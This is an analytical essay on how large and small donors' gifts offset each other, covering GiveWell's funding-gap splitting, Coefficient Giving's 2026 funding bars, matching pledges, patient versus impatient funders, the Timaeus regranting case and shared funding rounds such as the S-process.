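In May 2016, Karnofsky discussed the three policies with Ali, the economist who described the 1/n rule. Ali told GiveWell that the harm from funging might take a couple of years to appear. People in laboratory experiments also take time to respond when their incentives change.

Splitting was new to Ali, who thought it was defensible. It creates a sequential game, in which Good Ventures moves first and individuals then decide what to do about a gap they can see. Ali preferred this to a game in which everyone decides at once without communicating. Unlike a match, splitting also gives individuals a definite amount to raise.

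The 1/n rule supports an even split only if Good Ventures counts as one party and all the individuals together count as the other. If each of several thousand donors counts separately, Good Ventures' share is tiny. If each donor counts in proportion to their money, its share is far above half. The rule includes no way to decide which method of counting is right.

Ali also suggested combining splitting with partial funging. Good Ventures would pay half of each gap, wait to see what individuals gave, and then fill part of the remainder. In the $10 million example, suppose the foundation pays $5 million and later fills half of what is left. If small donors give $4 million, the foundation adds $500,000 and the charity gets $9.5 million. The offset rate is 0.5, halfway between funging and splitting.

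In another version, the foundation adds whatever is needed to fill at least 80% of the gap. If small donors give $2 million, the foundation adds $1 million to bring the total to $8 million. If they give $4 million, it adds nothing. So φ is 1 until small donors have given $3 million, and 0 after that.

A donor with an alternative worth 8 should then give to the charity only if other donors will bring the total above $3 million. If all the donors expect that, they all give, but if none of them do, they all give elsewhere and the charity gets $8 million. Filling half of the remainder avoids this problem because φ is the same for every donor.

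Ali also suggested announcing a target for individual donors without revealing Good Ventures' grant, but GiveWell thought this conflicted with its commitment to transparency.

### A fixed budget replaces the rule

The $44.4 million rule lasted one year. In *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended $50 million for the top charities, a figure not based on the size of their funding gaps. He still favoured splitting for the hardest coordination problems but no longer thought it relevant to this decision.

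He had changed his estimate of how much good the "last dollar" would do, meaning the money Good Ventures would spend after funding all its better options. In 2015, he had compared grants with direct cash transfers. A year later, he tentatively guessed that the last dollar would do more good than a gift to the top charities.

He illustrated this with four ways in which Good Ventures might find a better use for billions of dollars, such as work on risks from advanced AI. If each has an independent 10% chance of producing a last dollar five times as good as the top charities, the chance that at least one does is

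1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34

Even if the last dollar were worthless in all other cases, it would be worth an average of 1.7 times as much as a dollar to the top charities (0.34 × 5).

Taken alone, this was a reason to give the charities as little as possible. But Karnofsky kept the grant close to the previous year's level because his view was unstable. Switching between the lowest and highest reasonable amounts could move more than $100 million a year, which would make it hard for charities and other donors to plan. He also wanted some of the money to go to conventional charity in case he was badly wrong about the rest.

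A fixed budget gives small donors much the same incentive as splitting. If someone gives $1 million to the first charity on the list, Good Ventures can move $1 million of its budget to the next one, so φ may be 1 for the first charity. But the top charities as a group still receive $1 million more.

### Should Good Ventures have paid for everything?

*GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, by the blogger Benjamin Hoffman, calls it strange that Good Ventures, a foundation planning to give away about $10 billion, would leave the top charities short of money. Hoffman's longer essay, *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*, considers two possible reasons. If Good Ventures had better uses for its money, it should have cut its grants to the top charities, perhaps to zero. If it had no better uses, but other donors would otherwise spend their money on something even worse, it should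 have given the top charities as little as it could get away with.

Hoffman also objected to treating other donors as adversaries. The bakeries' game in the first section is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. When the same players meet repeatedly, they can do better by cooperating as long as the other side does. Individual donors had not stopped cooperating, so Hoffman asked why Good Ventures should stop first. Hoffman also argued that because Good Ventures was so much richer, its fair share looked more like 80% or above.

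Karnofsky replied that splitting was meant to approximate the deal a friendly discussion with individual donors would have produced. He expected their giving to grow, but more slowly if Good Ventures paid for everything, so basing Good Ventures' share on their current giving would have set it too high. He also had little time to decide, and full funding would have been hard to reverse if donors began to leave every cause Good Ventures entered.

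#### Where the small donors' money would go

Karnofsky's main argument was that if Good Ventures had filled the gaps, small donors would have used their money in ways that did less good. He thought Good Ventures' own money would have done slightly more good, but he guessed that this gain would have been smaller than the loss.

The 2015 figures allow a rough check. Full funding would have cost Good Ventures another $44.4 million. Of this, $15 million would have replaced gifts from individuals, and the rest would have gone into gaps that otherwise stayed open. To keep the sums simple, suppose every dollar in these gaps is worth 10. Let n be the value of a dollar in Good Ventures' next use and a its value wherever the individuals would have given instead. Full funding does more good if

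44.4 × (10 − n) > 15 × (10 − a)

GiveWell estimated that bednets were about ten times as cost-effective as cash transfers. If the individuals had switched to cash transfers, a is 1 and the right-hand side is 135, so full funding is better whenever n is below about 7. If they had switched to something half as cost-effective as bednets, full funding is better whenever n is below about 8.3.

So the argument for splitting depends on Good Ventures having another use for its money that was at least 70% as good as the top charities. Karnofsky replied that he had thought the last dollar was worse than the top charities, but not by much, which would meet that threshold. But the original post used cash transfers as the benchmark, which would make n equal to 1 and full funding clearly better. GiveWell did warn at the time that this benchmark might be too low.

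The calculation covers only one year. Nobody tested whether full funding would have stopped individual giving from growing, but if it had, the later losses could have been much larger than $15 million a year.

#### What donors believed

Hoffman also complained that partial funding could mislead donors by suggesting that there wasn't enough money to go round and that Good Ventures considered the top charities one of its best options. Hoffman called this "funding gap theater" and proposed offering refunds to donors who felt misled. Karnofsky answered that GiveWell had explained openly why it was leaving a gap. The simplest impression a donor might form was that a gift would pay for bednets nobody would otherwise buy. Karnofsky thought this was about right, as it was with φ at 0.

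Hoffman's more practical worry was that large funders discourage others from looking into projects. Some people had avoided investigating a project because they thought Open Philanthropy might be looking at it. Hoffman wanted Open Philanthropy to list the investigations it was planning, running or had abandoned. Karnofsky saw some value in this but declined, partly because grantees might count on money that never came. He invited people to ask instead.

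### The 2026 surge

Coefficient Giving now handles the problem by comparing funding bars. In December 2025, it set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. In July 2026, it raised this to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). It did so mainly because it expected much more money for global health in the coming years, from Good Ventures and other funders, and wanted charities to expand before that money arrived.

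Coefficient and GiveWell measure cost-effectiveness in different units. Each dollar granted at Coefficient's old bar of 2,000x does as much good as giving $2,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. GiveWell uses multiples of its own benchmark.

| Funding bar | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **GiveWell** | 8x | 6x |
| **Coefficient, in its own units** | 2,000x | 1,000x |
| **Coefficient, in GiveWell's units** | about 9x | about 4.5x |

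By July, GiveWell's bar was higher than Coefficient's, so Coefficient had reason to move money to GiveWell. If GiveWell's bar stays higher, Coefficient may send more money or raise its own bar.

#### How equal bars offset other gifts

This policy makes Coefficient's grants depend on what GiveWell's other donors do. Suppose the value of the last dollar falls by α for each extra million that GiveWell receives, and by β for each extra million in Coefficient's other global health work. The bars start out equal, and other donors then give GiveWell d million more. Coefficient moves m million out of GiveWell to make them equal again, so

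α(d − m) = βm

and the offset rate m/d is

φ = α / (α + β)

Coefficient thinks returns fall more slowly at GiveWell than in its own work, so α is smaller than β and φ is below 0.5. If α is a third of β, φ is 0.25. Even then, a donor who trusts Coefficient's comparison loses almost nothing, because the two bars are equal.

There is some evidence of this kind of adjustment. GiveWell had expected to raise $421 million in 2024 from sources other than Coefficient, but raised $307 million. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) gives the shortfall as one reason GiveWell's best unfunded projects looked better than before. A more important reason was Coefficient's revised conversion between the two sets of units, which made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% more cost-effective. A small donor trying to predict φ could easily have missed this revision.

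#### Donors who take their money elsewhere

Coefficient Giving acknowledged that an extra dollar to GiveWell would now do less good than in the past couple of years, and that some donors might want to leave. It called some of this "perfectly rational" but warned against overreacting. It said the news shouldn't affect donors choosing between GiveWell and Coefficient's other global health work, since it was trying to keep the two equally good at the margin. It also thought giving now was still better than waiting a year, because the money would help charities prepare for larger sums.

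A donor can have good reason to leave GiveWell even without funging. The $1 billion is already set for 2026, so a gift this year doesn't reduce it and φ is 0. But the bar has fallen from 8x to 6x, so a marginal dollar may fund a project that is a quarter less cost-effective. A donor with an alternative worth 7x should have stayed in December and could reasonably leave now.

#### Is GiveWell's total fixed?

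The argument for leaving GiveWell is stronger if it can't spend any more this year. Jack Lewars, who founded an advisory firm for major donors, pointed out that Coefficient's money would cover most or all of the grants GiveWell expected to make in 2026. Other donors could therefore help smaller organisations grow and return to GiveWell later if it needed them. His advice was mainly for people giving millions, and he thought little had changed for those giving thousands. Lewars manages a fund that might benefit from this advice.

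A GiveWell employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that this treated GiveWell's total as fixed. Earlier in the year, many people had assumed GiveWell could grant at most $500 million to $600 million. When it expected more money, it roughly doubled its plans. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) also says that the needs far exceed its resources, and forecasts that its grants for the year will approach or exceed $1 billion.

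Lewars answered that the total only needed a limit, and that GiveWell had often received more than it granted. He would bet on the same happening in 2026. Some evidence supports him. GiveWell (2025) reports that it raised $415 million in 2024 and directed $397 million. If other donors give about the $307 million they gave that year, GiveWell will receive roughly $1.3 billion in 2026, well above the $1 billion it hopes to grant.

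Staff time also seems to limit GiveWell's grantmaking. Its research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years, and GiveWell lists this growth among the reasons it can now make more grants. Lowering its cost-effectiveness bar from 8x to 6x accounts for only about $90 million of this year's grants. Even when Coefficient Giving had committed just $175 million, it expected practical constraints to prevent GiveWell from spending it all in 2026.

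GiveWell has shown that it can grow quickly, so next year's total may be much higher. But a gift made late in 2026 will probably pay for grants in 2027 or later. For a donor who wants results this year, this delay matters more than the lower bar.

Coefficient's attitude to other donors has also changed. In 2015, Good Ventures held back partly because it feared that funding everything would drive other donors away. Now it is spending heavily before they arrive, in the hope that they will take over. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes the increase in spending as a one-off and says the field should depend less on any single funder, including Coefficient.

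### Public rules for AI safety grants

No large AI safety funder appears to have published a rule like the one from 2015, under which it would pay a fixed share of the funding gap. Coefficient's funding bar helps donors guess which projects it would support, but not how its grant would change if those donors gave first. Some grantees limit how much of their funding can come from one funder, which creates implicit matches that vary between organisations.

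Matching is the only one of the three policies with detailed public terms. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains how applicants can request part of a grant as a *matching pledge*. The applicant chooses a matching rate, the amount it wants as an ordinary grant before any matching, and a target for outside donations. The largest possible pledge is the matching rate multiplied by that target.

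In the fund's example, a hypothetical institute asks for the first $35,000 as an ordinary grant and wants to raise $50,000 from outside donors with a two-to-one match, so the fund would pledge at most $100,000 in matching money. If the fund recommends $100,000 in total, the institute gets $35,000 outright and a pledge of $65,000. Each outside dollar then brings in $2 from the fund until donors have given $32,500. The offset rate is −2 up to that point and 0 afterwards.

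Applicants have a reason to accept these conditions. The software that calculates the grants counts the outside money a pledge is likely to bring in, so it gives more weight to applications that accept them. A lower rate adds more weight because the institute has to raise more outside money for each dollar pledged.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $34.3 million across all causes in 2025, of which $9.7 million (28%) was in matching pledges. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists many AI safety groups among the recipients. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, was due to receive $1.39 million of its $1.61 million as a match, and METR $428,000 of its $548,000. The grants directory Granted AI lists the programme as continuing in 2026.

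A donor should check several details before relying on a pledge:

- Pledges are not legally binding.
- The fund pays out only if the group has earned at least $10,000 in matching money that quarter.
- Gifts that donors had already promised can count, if the money arrives after the fund announces the pledge.
- Money that comes directly or indirectly from the round's own funders does not count.

The last condition matters more now that Moskovitz has joined Tallinn as a funder. A Coefficient grant paid for by Good Ventures would presumably not earn a match in a round that Moskovitz funds, so the largest source of AI safety money may not count as outside money.

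Coefficient has also offered matches for particular recipients. In 2023, it offered to match donations to the Long-Term Future Fund at two to one, up to $3.5 million, to make the fund less dependent on Coefficient's money. Donors had used up the whole match by 21 December, according to *EA Funds organisational update*, so later donations were not matched.

Splitting may be less useful between the main AI safety funders, because GiveWell designed it for donors it couldn't negotiate with. A dozen institutions can ask each other what they plan to give. The Anthropic employees who may soon start giving are more like GiveWell's individual donors, because there are too many of them for a foundation to bargain with each one. If Coefficient published the share of a project's funding gap that it would leave open, these employees would at least know how much their gifts could add.

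## How offsets work across years

A foundation that ignores a gift this year may still react to it next year. Under splitting, the foundation pays a fixed share of a funding gap whatever small donors give, so φ is 0 within the year. But if part of the gap is still open a year later, the foundation includes what remains in its new calculation, and that amount is smaller because of the gift.

### Gaps that carry over

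Suppose a charity has a $10 million funding gap that carries over each year until it is filled. Each January, a foundation pays half of what remains. One year, a donor gives $100,000 just after the foundation has paid. The following January, the gap is $100,000 smaller than it would have been, so the foundation pays $50,000 less. The year after that, it pays $25,000 less than it would have.

| Years after the gift | Total the foundation has withdrawn | Charity is still ahead by | Offset rate φ |
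|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | $0 | $100,000 | 0 |
| **1** | $50,000 | $50,000 | 0.50 |
| **2** | $75,000 | $25,000 | 0.75 |
| **3** | $87,500 | $12,500 | 0.875 |
| **5** | $96,875 | $3,125 | 0.97 |

If the foundation pays a share s of the remaining gap at each review, then after k reviews

φ = 1 − (1 − s)^k

New needs don't change how much of the gift is offset, because they would have arisen without the gift too. The number of reviews matters more than the number of years. A foundation that reviewed the remaining gap every month and paid half of it each time would offset 97% of the gift within five months.

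The gift still gets work done sooner. Half of the money would otherwise have come a year later, a quarter two years later, and so on, for an average delay of two years. For research that has to be ready before a certain AI system exists, getting the money two years sooner could account for most of the gift's value.

GiveWell's 2015 rule lasted only a year, so donors never went through repeated rounds of it.

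#### Needs that lapse

Some gaps close because the chance is gone. The researcher takes another job, or the government finishes its consultation. Suppose a share x of any unfilled gap lapses each year. Of a $100 gift, $100x pays for work that would have been lost in the first year. The foundation would have filled half of the rest, and the other half would have faced another year of losses. Adding up all the years, the share of the gift that permanently adds to the charity's work is

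2x / (1 + x)

| Share of the gap that lapses each year | Lasting addition from $100 | Eventual φ |
|---|---|---|
| **10%** | $18 | 0.82 |
| **25%** | $40 | 0.60 |
| **50%** | $67 | 0.33 |

A foreseeable deadline may do little to protect a gift from being offset. Suppose $100 million of new needs appear each year, and each need lapses if it is still unmet at the end of the following year. The foundation pays for half of the outstanding needs each year, and the charity meets the oldest first. In the first year the foundation pays $50 million and leaves $50 million unmet. In the second it pays $75 million of the $150 million outstanding, which covers all the old needs and $25 million of the new ones. The unmet amount rises towards $100 million over time, but the foundation always pays enough to meet the oldest needs before they lapse, so none would have lapsed without the donor's gift.

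A foundation could avoid the problem by paying half of each year's *new* gap. Past gifts would then have no effect on its grants, but old gaps would stay open unless small donors filled them.

Growth has the opposite effect. If $100,000 today lets a young organisation use $150,000 more next year, its gap next year is a net $50,000 larger. A foundation that pays half of the gap then gives $25,000 more, so the offset rate for that year is −0.25.

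### Money still unspent when transformative AI arrives

When a gift replaces money a foundation would have spent, the foundation may save that money for later years. The gift then does good only if the foundation spends the savings while they are still useful. Transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, might arrive before the foundation spends them. Any money left could be too late to make AI safer, and it might add little to other causes in a world that has become far richer or far worse.

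A simple model puts a number on this. Suppose a foundation would have funded the target in full, so φ is 1, and that it only ever funds projects as good as the target. It spends a fraction f of its present assets each year until the money is gone. If transformative AI arrives in Y years, the foundation will have spent a share fY of its money, or all of it if fY is more than 1. With t as the good a dollar does at the target, a donated dollar is worth

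V = t × min(fY, 1)

Take a target worth 10 and a foundation that spends 5% of its present assets a year, so that it runs out in 20 years. Suppose transformative AI has a 25% chance of arriving in 3 years, a 25% chance of arriving in 10 and a 50% chance of arriving in 40. The expected share spent is

0.25 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.66

The gift is worth 6.6, so a project worth 7 that no large funder supports is a better choice. The average arrival time in this example is 23 years. The foundation will have spent everything by then, so a donor who used only the average would see no loss.

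The result depends on when the foundation spends the extra dollar. The model spreads it evenly over the 20 years. If the foundation instead keeps its annual spending fixed and uses the saving to continue slightly longer, it spends the extra dollar last, and the gift is worth 5. If it spends the dollar next year on an equally good project, the gift is worth nearly 10.

A foundation might also notice that time is running out and spend faster. If there is a 50% chance that it does, and money spent in a hurry does 60% as much good, this recovers 30% of the expected loss and raises the gift's value to 7.6.

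Coefficient Giving already seems to differ from the foundation in the model. It expects to commit about six times as much to AI safety and security this year as the $168 million it committed in 2024, and last year it set up a team to plan for transformative AI within the next few years. The discount for unspent savings is therefore probably smaller for its AI work than the example suggests, though a shortage of staff could still delay spending some of the money it saves.

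### Patient and impatient funders

In the one-period model, funders chose how much to give. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic Public Good Provision under Time Preference Heterogeneity*, fixes each funder's total budget for a public good and asks when they will spend it. The two funders differ only in their *discount rate*, which is how much less they value a benefit for each year it is delayed.

Suppose the impatient funder's discount rate is 10% a year and the patient funder's is 2%. Each has $100 million, investments earn 5% a year, and the value of a year's work is the logarithm of total spending on it. If each funder cared only about its own projects, it would spend a percentage of its remaining assets equal to its discount rate each year. In the first year, the impatient funder would spend $10 million and the patient funder would spend $2 million.

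When a patient and an impatient funder care about the same good, the patient funder gives nothing at first. Spending in each year is like a separate project, and the impatient funder already spends more in the early years than the patient funder thinks is best. Another dollar spent early is worth less to the patient funder than a dollar invested for later, so it saves until the impatient funder has run out of money and then pays for everything. Even a very small difference in discount rates produces this complete split between early and late funding.

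| | Both fix their plans at once | Impatient funder goes first |
|---|---|---|
| **Impatient funder runs out after** | 17.9 years | 11.8 years |
| **Total spending at the start, $ million a year** | 12.0 | 14.5 |
| **Just before the patient funder takes over** | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| **Just after** | 4.9 | 3.6 |

In the right-hand column, the impatient funder takes advantage of the patient one by spending quickly, knowing that the other will pay for the later years.

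Real funders can watch each other and change their plans. Trammell finds many equilibria in that case, but only one in which, whatever has happened so far, the impatient funder pays first and the patient funder pays afterwards. That equilibrium matches the right-hand column. In Varian's model, a leader had to credibly promise not to give more later, which is difficult. In Trammell's, the impatient funder only has to spend its money, because spent money can't be saved for later.

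#### What they could agree on instead

This outcome is wasteful because spending suddenly falls by 55%, and both funders would prefer a smoother path. In this example, both do better if each spends as it would have alone, with the impatient funder spending 10% of its remaining assets a year and the patient funder 2%. Total spending then starts at $12 million and has no sudden drop. The improvement is worth as much to the impatient funder as 7% more spending every year, and to the patient funder as about 1% more.

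The patient funder would still be tempted to hold its money back while the other spends. Trammell proves that any outcome both prefer to the wasteful one can be an equilibrium, because each can threaten to return to the wasteful pattern if the other cheats. They don't need a contract, but each has to see quickly what the other is spending. The proof also assumes two funders, safe investments and full knowledge of each other's preferences.

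#### Does a patient funder of AI safety save?

Trammell points out that a funder who will spend its money on preventing human extinction either way is choosing between preventing some risk now and perhaps more of it later. The benefit of survival to every later generation is therefore not in itself a reason for a patient funder to spend early. At 5% interest, a dollar grows to $1.63 in ten years. If each dollar then reduces risk 80% as much as a dollar does today, waiting achieves 1.3 times the reduction, and a patient enough funder waits. If each dollar reduces risk only half as much, waiting achieves 0.8 times the reduction, and patient and impatient funders alike spend now.

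So the case for saving depends on whether good opportunities will still exist later. A funder that thinks there is a 10% chance each year that transformative AI will make its money useless has reason to act like the impatient funder, however much it cares about future generations. One that expects a slower transition has reason to hold money until after the others have spent theirs.

Payout rules can prevent a patient funder from waiting to spend until other funders have run out of money. US charitable foundations, for example, must pay out at least 5% of their assets a year. In Trammell's model, a small patient funder among large impatient ones would give up almost its whole budget to escape such a minimum. Its money is worth most to it after the others have run out, and the rule forces it to spend before then.

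### The Timaeus case

An early gift can also bring in later money. The best-known example in AI safety is Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. In August 2023 it received $143,200 for a six-month project from four *regrantors* at Manifund, which gives each regrantor a budget to grant as they see fit. The main regrantor, Evan Hubinger, had mentored the group's co-founder Jesse Hoogland.

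Timaeus announced its launch that October and said it could use another $500,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave it $455,000 later that autumn. A later Manifund appeal for $670,000 raised $80,680, according to Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), and the UK's AI Security Institute, Coefficient and SFF supplied the rest of what the organization needed to keep going.

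Manifund counts two grants from Coefficient in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, lists two grants totaling $1,557,000, but its list may leave out a later grant.

In June 2026, Timaeus merged with researchers from the AI Security Institute to form a new nonprofit, Resolution. Coefficient gave it $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of this is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power it needs.

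#### The 53-fold return

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates what the first donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup. The estimate attributes 20% of Resolution's grant, or $32 million, to Timaeus. Dividing this by the $599,700 that Timaeus raised in 2023 gives a 53-fold return. The regrantors' $143,200 would then be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's regranting programme has spent in total.

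The calculation treats all the donations in a year as one funding round and assumes that Timaeus sells the same share of itself each year. But a startup's existing investors own a smaller share after each new round. If the share sold is 20%, the 2023 donors' stake shrinks by a fifth in each of the next three years, to about half its original size, and the return is 27-fold. The table shows the effect of this change and others, each made separately.

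| Change to the calculation | Return | Value of the $143,200 |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 53x | $7.6 million |
| **Count only the certain $108 million** | 36x | $5.2 million |
| **Later rounds dilute the stake by 20% each** | 27x | $3.9 million |
| **Timaeus gets 5% of the credit** | 13x | $1.9 million |
| **10% chance that it all depended on the early gift** | 5x | $0.8 million |

Nobody can say what share of the credit is right. Four of the seven founders Resolution lists came from Timaeus, and Resolution says the two teams' earlier work together was one reason for the merger. But Coefficient describes the grant as support for a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who came from the AI Security Institute. Coefficient might have funded an organisation led by Irving even if Timaeus had never existed.

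The other funders also deserve credit. If Timaeus would have closed without Manifund's money, and would also have closed without SFF's, each funder can truthfully say that all of Timaeus's later work depended on its money. Adding up these claims counts the same work more than once.

When the group applied on Manifund, it had no other money but had already sent similar requests to SFF and another grantmaker, Lightspeed. Jesse Richardson, who works at Manifund, thinks the group would probably have received the later funding even without the regrants. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson (2025) writes that the main benefits were starting several months earlier and having more financial security. Hoogland, however, is "pretty sure" that the public support played a significant role in later grants, though as a grateful grantee he isn't a neutral judge.

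Starting several months earlier is a benefit, perhaps a large one in a fast-moving field. But that is a much smaller claim than a 53-fold return, and the calculation doesn't measure how much the earlier start is worth.

#### Choosing the winner afterwards

Manifund picked Timaeus as its example after seeing how its grants turned out. In its 2026 fundraising post, Manifund argues that a few successes can prove a programme's value because most of the good in giving comes from a few big hits. This is a fair defence of a programme with many failures, but the return has to cover the whole budget. Even on Manifund's own figure, the $7.6 million is only about 1.5 times the $5.2 million it has spent on regrants. After the dilution described above, it is less than the budget, so the other grants would have to make up the difference.

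Manifund estimates a tenfold return on $335,000 for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, but that money arrived after $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF. Richardson lists three regrants that he considers a poor fit for the programme. They total $550,000, nearly four times the regrant to Timaeus. He thinks the groups do good work, but two already had other backers, and in the third case the regrantor was funding a project of his own organisation.

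The growth in Coefficient's AI commitments also helped. It was so fast that a group could have expected its grants to grow over the period just by staying open.

Even if the 53-fold return is real, it measures only money raised. Coefficient would have spent the $32 million on something else. If Resolution does 20% more good per dollar than that other use, the grant adds as much good as $6.4 million of Coefficient's ordinary spending would, and the early donors can claim only part of that gain.

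Richardson describes a smaller case in which the link between earlier and later funding is easier to follow. Gavin Leech wanted between $8,000 and $17,000 to update a review of AI safety research, and two regrantors gave $9,000. Open Philanthropy then added $5,000, after a staff member learned about the proposal from a Manifund post. If the $5,000 was a response to the regrants, φ was −0.56. But the publicity may have mattered more than the regrants, and a post about an unfunded proposal might have led to the same grant.

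### Repaying the early funder

Early funders who expect a larger funder to arrive soon face the giver's dilemma, which Manifund calls "funder chicken". A commenter on Manifund's post suggested that if a small funder gives a group $50,000 and Coefficient later gives it $500,000, the group should use $50,000 of the new grant to repay the small funder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does something similar by deducting its early "speculation grants" from the later recommendation, according to its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023).

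The group ends up with the same funding under repayment as under a full offset, $500,000 in total, with $50,000 of it arriving early. Under ordinary funging, Coefficient keeps the spare $50,000, but with repayment the small funder gets it and can spend it on another grant. The small funder no longer has to worry about how useful Coefficient's marginal dollar is, and a project that Coefficient will probably support becomes attractive instead of pointless.

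The same money also pays for more early grants. If 80% of it comes back each time, a dollar eventually pays for $5 of early grants (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …). If 50% comes back, it pays for $2.

The commenter thought the arrangement would be useful if small funders are faster and do more good per dollar. But it could also encourage them to fund whatever Coefficient is about to fund anyway, because that is the safest way to get repaid. A small funder that does this only gets a project its money a few weeks sooner. Gifts to projects that Coefficient will never support are the least likely to funge, but they would not be repaid.

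Repaying only the original sum also does little to encourage funding for risky projects. A funder that gives equal grants to ten groups, one of which later gets a large grant, recovers a tenth of its money. To recover all of it, the funder would need to get back ten times what it gave the successful group. Manifund would like a market that works roughly this way, where early donors can sell their share of the credit and fund new projects with the proceeds. The price would depend on who deserves credit for what, which is hard to settle even in the case of Timaeus.

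Speed is the easiest advantage to check, and that advantage may be shrinking. Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for a new institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety. When a large funder moves that fast, an early gift matters mainly for projects the funder hasn't heard of yet.

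## Shared funding rounds and rules for dividing the bill

A donor usually has to guess how other funders will react to a gift. In a shared funding round, funders enter their plans into the same software before anyone pays, and the software works out who funds what. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has used such a procedure, the *S-process*, for years. Lightcone Commons launched its own version in 2026.

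### The S-process

The S stands for simulation. Evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, read the applications and draw a *marginal value function* for each, a curve showing how much good the next dollar would do given how much the applicant already has. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), the software then goes through the recommenders in turn, each time spending some of that recommender's budget on whatever they value most at that point.

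Suppose two recommenders, Carla and Dev, have $300,000 each, and the software spends $100,000 per turn. The applicants are a research lab, a training course and a policy group. The table shows how much good each recommender thinks a dollar to each applicant would do. Carla sees no value in the policy group, and Dev sees none in the course.

| Value per dollar | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
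|---|---|---|---|
| **Carla: lab** | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| **Carla: course** | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| **Dev: lab** | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| **Dev: policy group** | 9 | 6 | 4 |

Carla goes first and gives the lab $100,000 (value 10). Dev gives the policy group $100,000 (9). Carla then gives the lab a second $100,000 (7), and Dev does the same for the policy group (6). Carla now prefers funding the course (6) to giving the lab a third payment (4), so she funds the course, and Dev gives the policy group a third $100,000 (4). The lab gets $200,000, the course $100,000 and the policy group $300,000.

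The policy group gets the most money even though Carla thinks it is worthless. SFF says the system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, so the results don't represent the recommenders' average opinion. Dev valued the lab's first $100,000 at 8, but he pays the lab nothing because Carla has already paid.

After a first calculation, the recommenders meet to discuss the applications and vote on which topics to take first. They redraw their curves as they change their minds, and the software recalculates until the last meeting ends.

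#### How funders choose between recommenders

Each funder draws similar curves for the recommenders. A funder might want its first $2 million to follow Carla's judgement and any further money to be split between Carla and Dev. Recommenders therefore don't know how much they will spend, so they have to rank projects well past the amount they expect to spend.

Oliver Habryka, who helped build the S-process, told Austin Chen that in the last step the funder sets the total amount with a slider and can see which grants another million dollars would produce. If the recommenders' reasoning looks poor, the funder can give less or pull out. In SFF's 2023 round, the funders could also adjust individual grants at the end, and they were free to make grants that the process hadn't endorsed.

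The slider shows the counterfactual effect of a funder's money within the round, but the software can't predict how anyone outside the round will react. If Coefficient Giving later cuts a grant to the lab by $100,000, the simulation will have overstated how much the lab gained from the round.

For its round in the second half of 2023, SFF waited for a parallel round, Lightspeed Grants, to finish first. Tallinn was the largest funder of both, and many groups had applied to both. SFF then took Lightspeed's decisions into account so that it wouldn't overfund the same applicants.

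Outside donors can also give after a round ends. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that the recommenders would have made if Tallinn had provided more money. A gift to one of these can't displace his money from that round, so φ is 0 for the round, but he may still react in the next one.

#### Leaving a project for somebody else

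In the example, Carla could do better by misreporting her views. Suppose she claims that every dollar to the lab is worth only 4. The software then funds the course on her first two turns. Dev funds the policy group on his first turn, but on his second the lab still has nothing, so he gives it its first $100,000. Carla gives the lab its second $100,000, and Dev funds the policy group again on his last turn.

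All three applicants now get $200,000. The lab gets as much as before, and Carla has moved $100,000 from Dev's favourite to the course. Habryka told Chen that the process has to guard against this tactic, in which recommenders rank a group low because they expect others to fund it. He wants the funder to decide last partly so that someone checks for it.

### Splitting the cost at Lightcone Commons

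Habryka's own platform, Lightcone Commons, keeps most of the S-process but has a more simply stated rule for sharing costs. Each funder and evaluator enters a *funding order*, the order in which they would spend money if they were alone in the round. When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The same rule applies when several funders want to follow the same evaluator.

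Suppose one funder is giving $10 million and another $5 million, and both think a project should get $3 million. The larger funder pays $2 million and the smaller one $1 million. If the smaller funder thinks the project should get only $1.5 million, the two split that part and pay $1 million and $0.5 million. The larger funder pays the other $1.5 million alone.

In the bargaining solution for two donors, the keener donor paid a larger share. Under this rule, a funder's keenness affects only whether it wants the project and up to what amount, so two funders who both want the whole project can't lower their shares by sounding less keen. The rule also settles how to count the parties, which was unclear when GiveWell divided funding gaps between one foundation and thousands of individuals. A funder that enters as two, with $2.5 million each, still pays $1 million in total.

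Funders pay a 5% fee on top of their grants, with 2% going to the evaluators they follow and 3% to the platform. A funder that would otherwise pay for all its projects alone saves money if other funders cover at least 5% of the cost.

#### Hiding an interest

If the smaller funder leaves the project out of its order, the larger one pays the whole $3 million and the smaller one saves $1 million for other things. The larger funder can do the same and save $2 million. The table shows what each pays, in millions of dollars, with the larger funder first.

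| | Smaller funder lists the project | Smaller funder hides its interest |
|---|---|---|
| **Larger funder lists the project** | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Larger funder hides its interest** | 0, 3 | 0, 0 (no project) |

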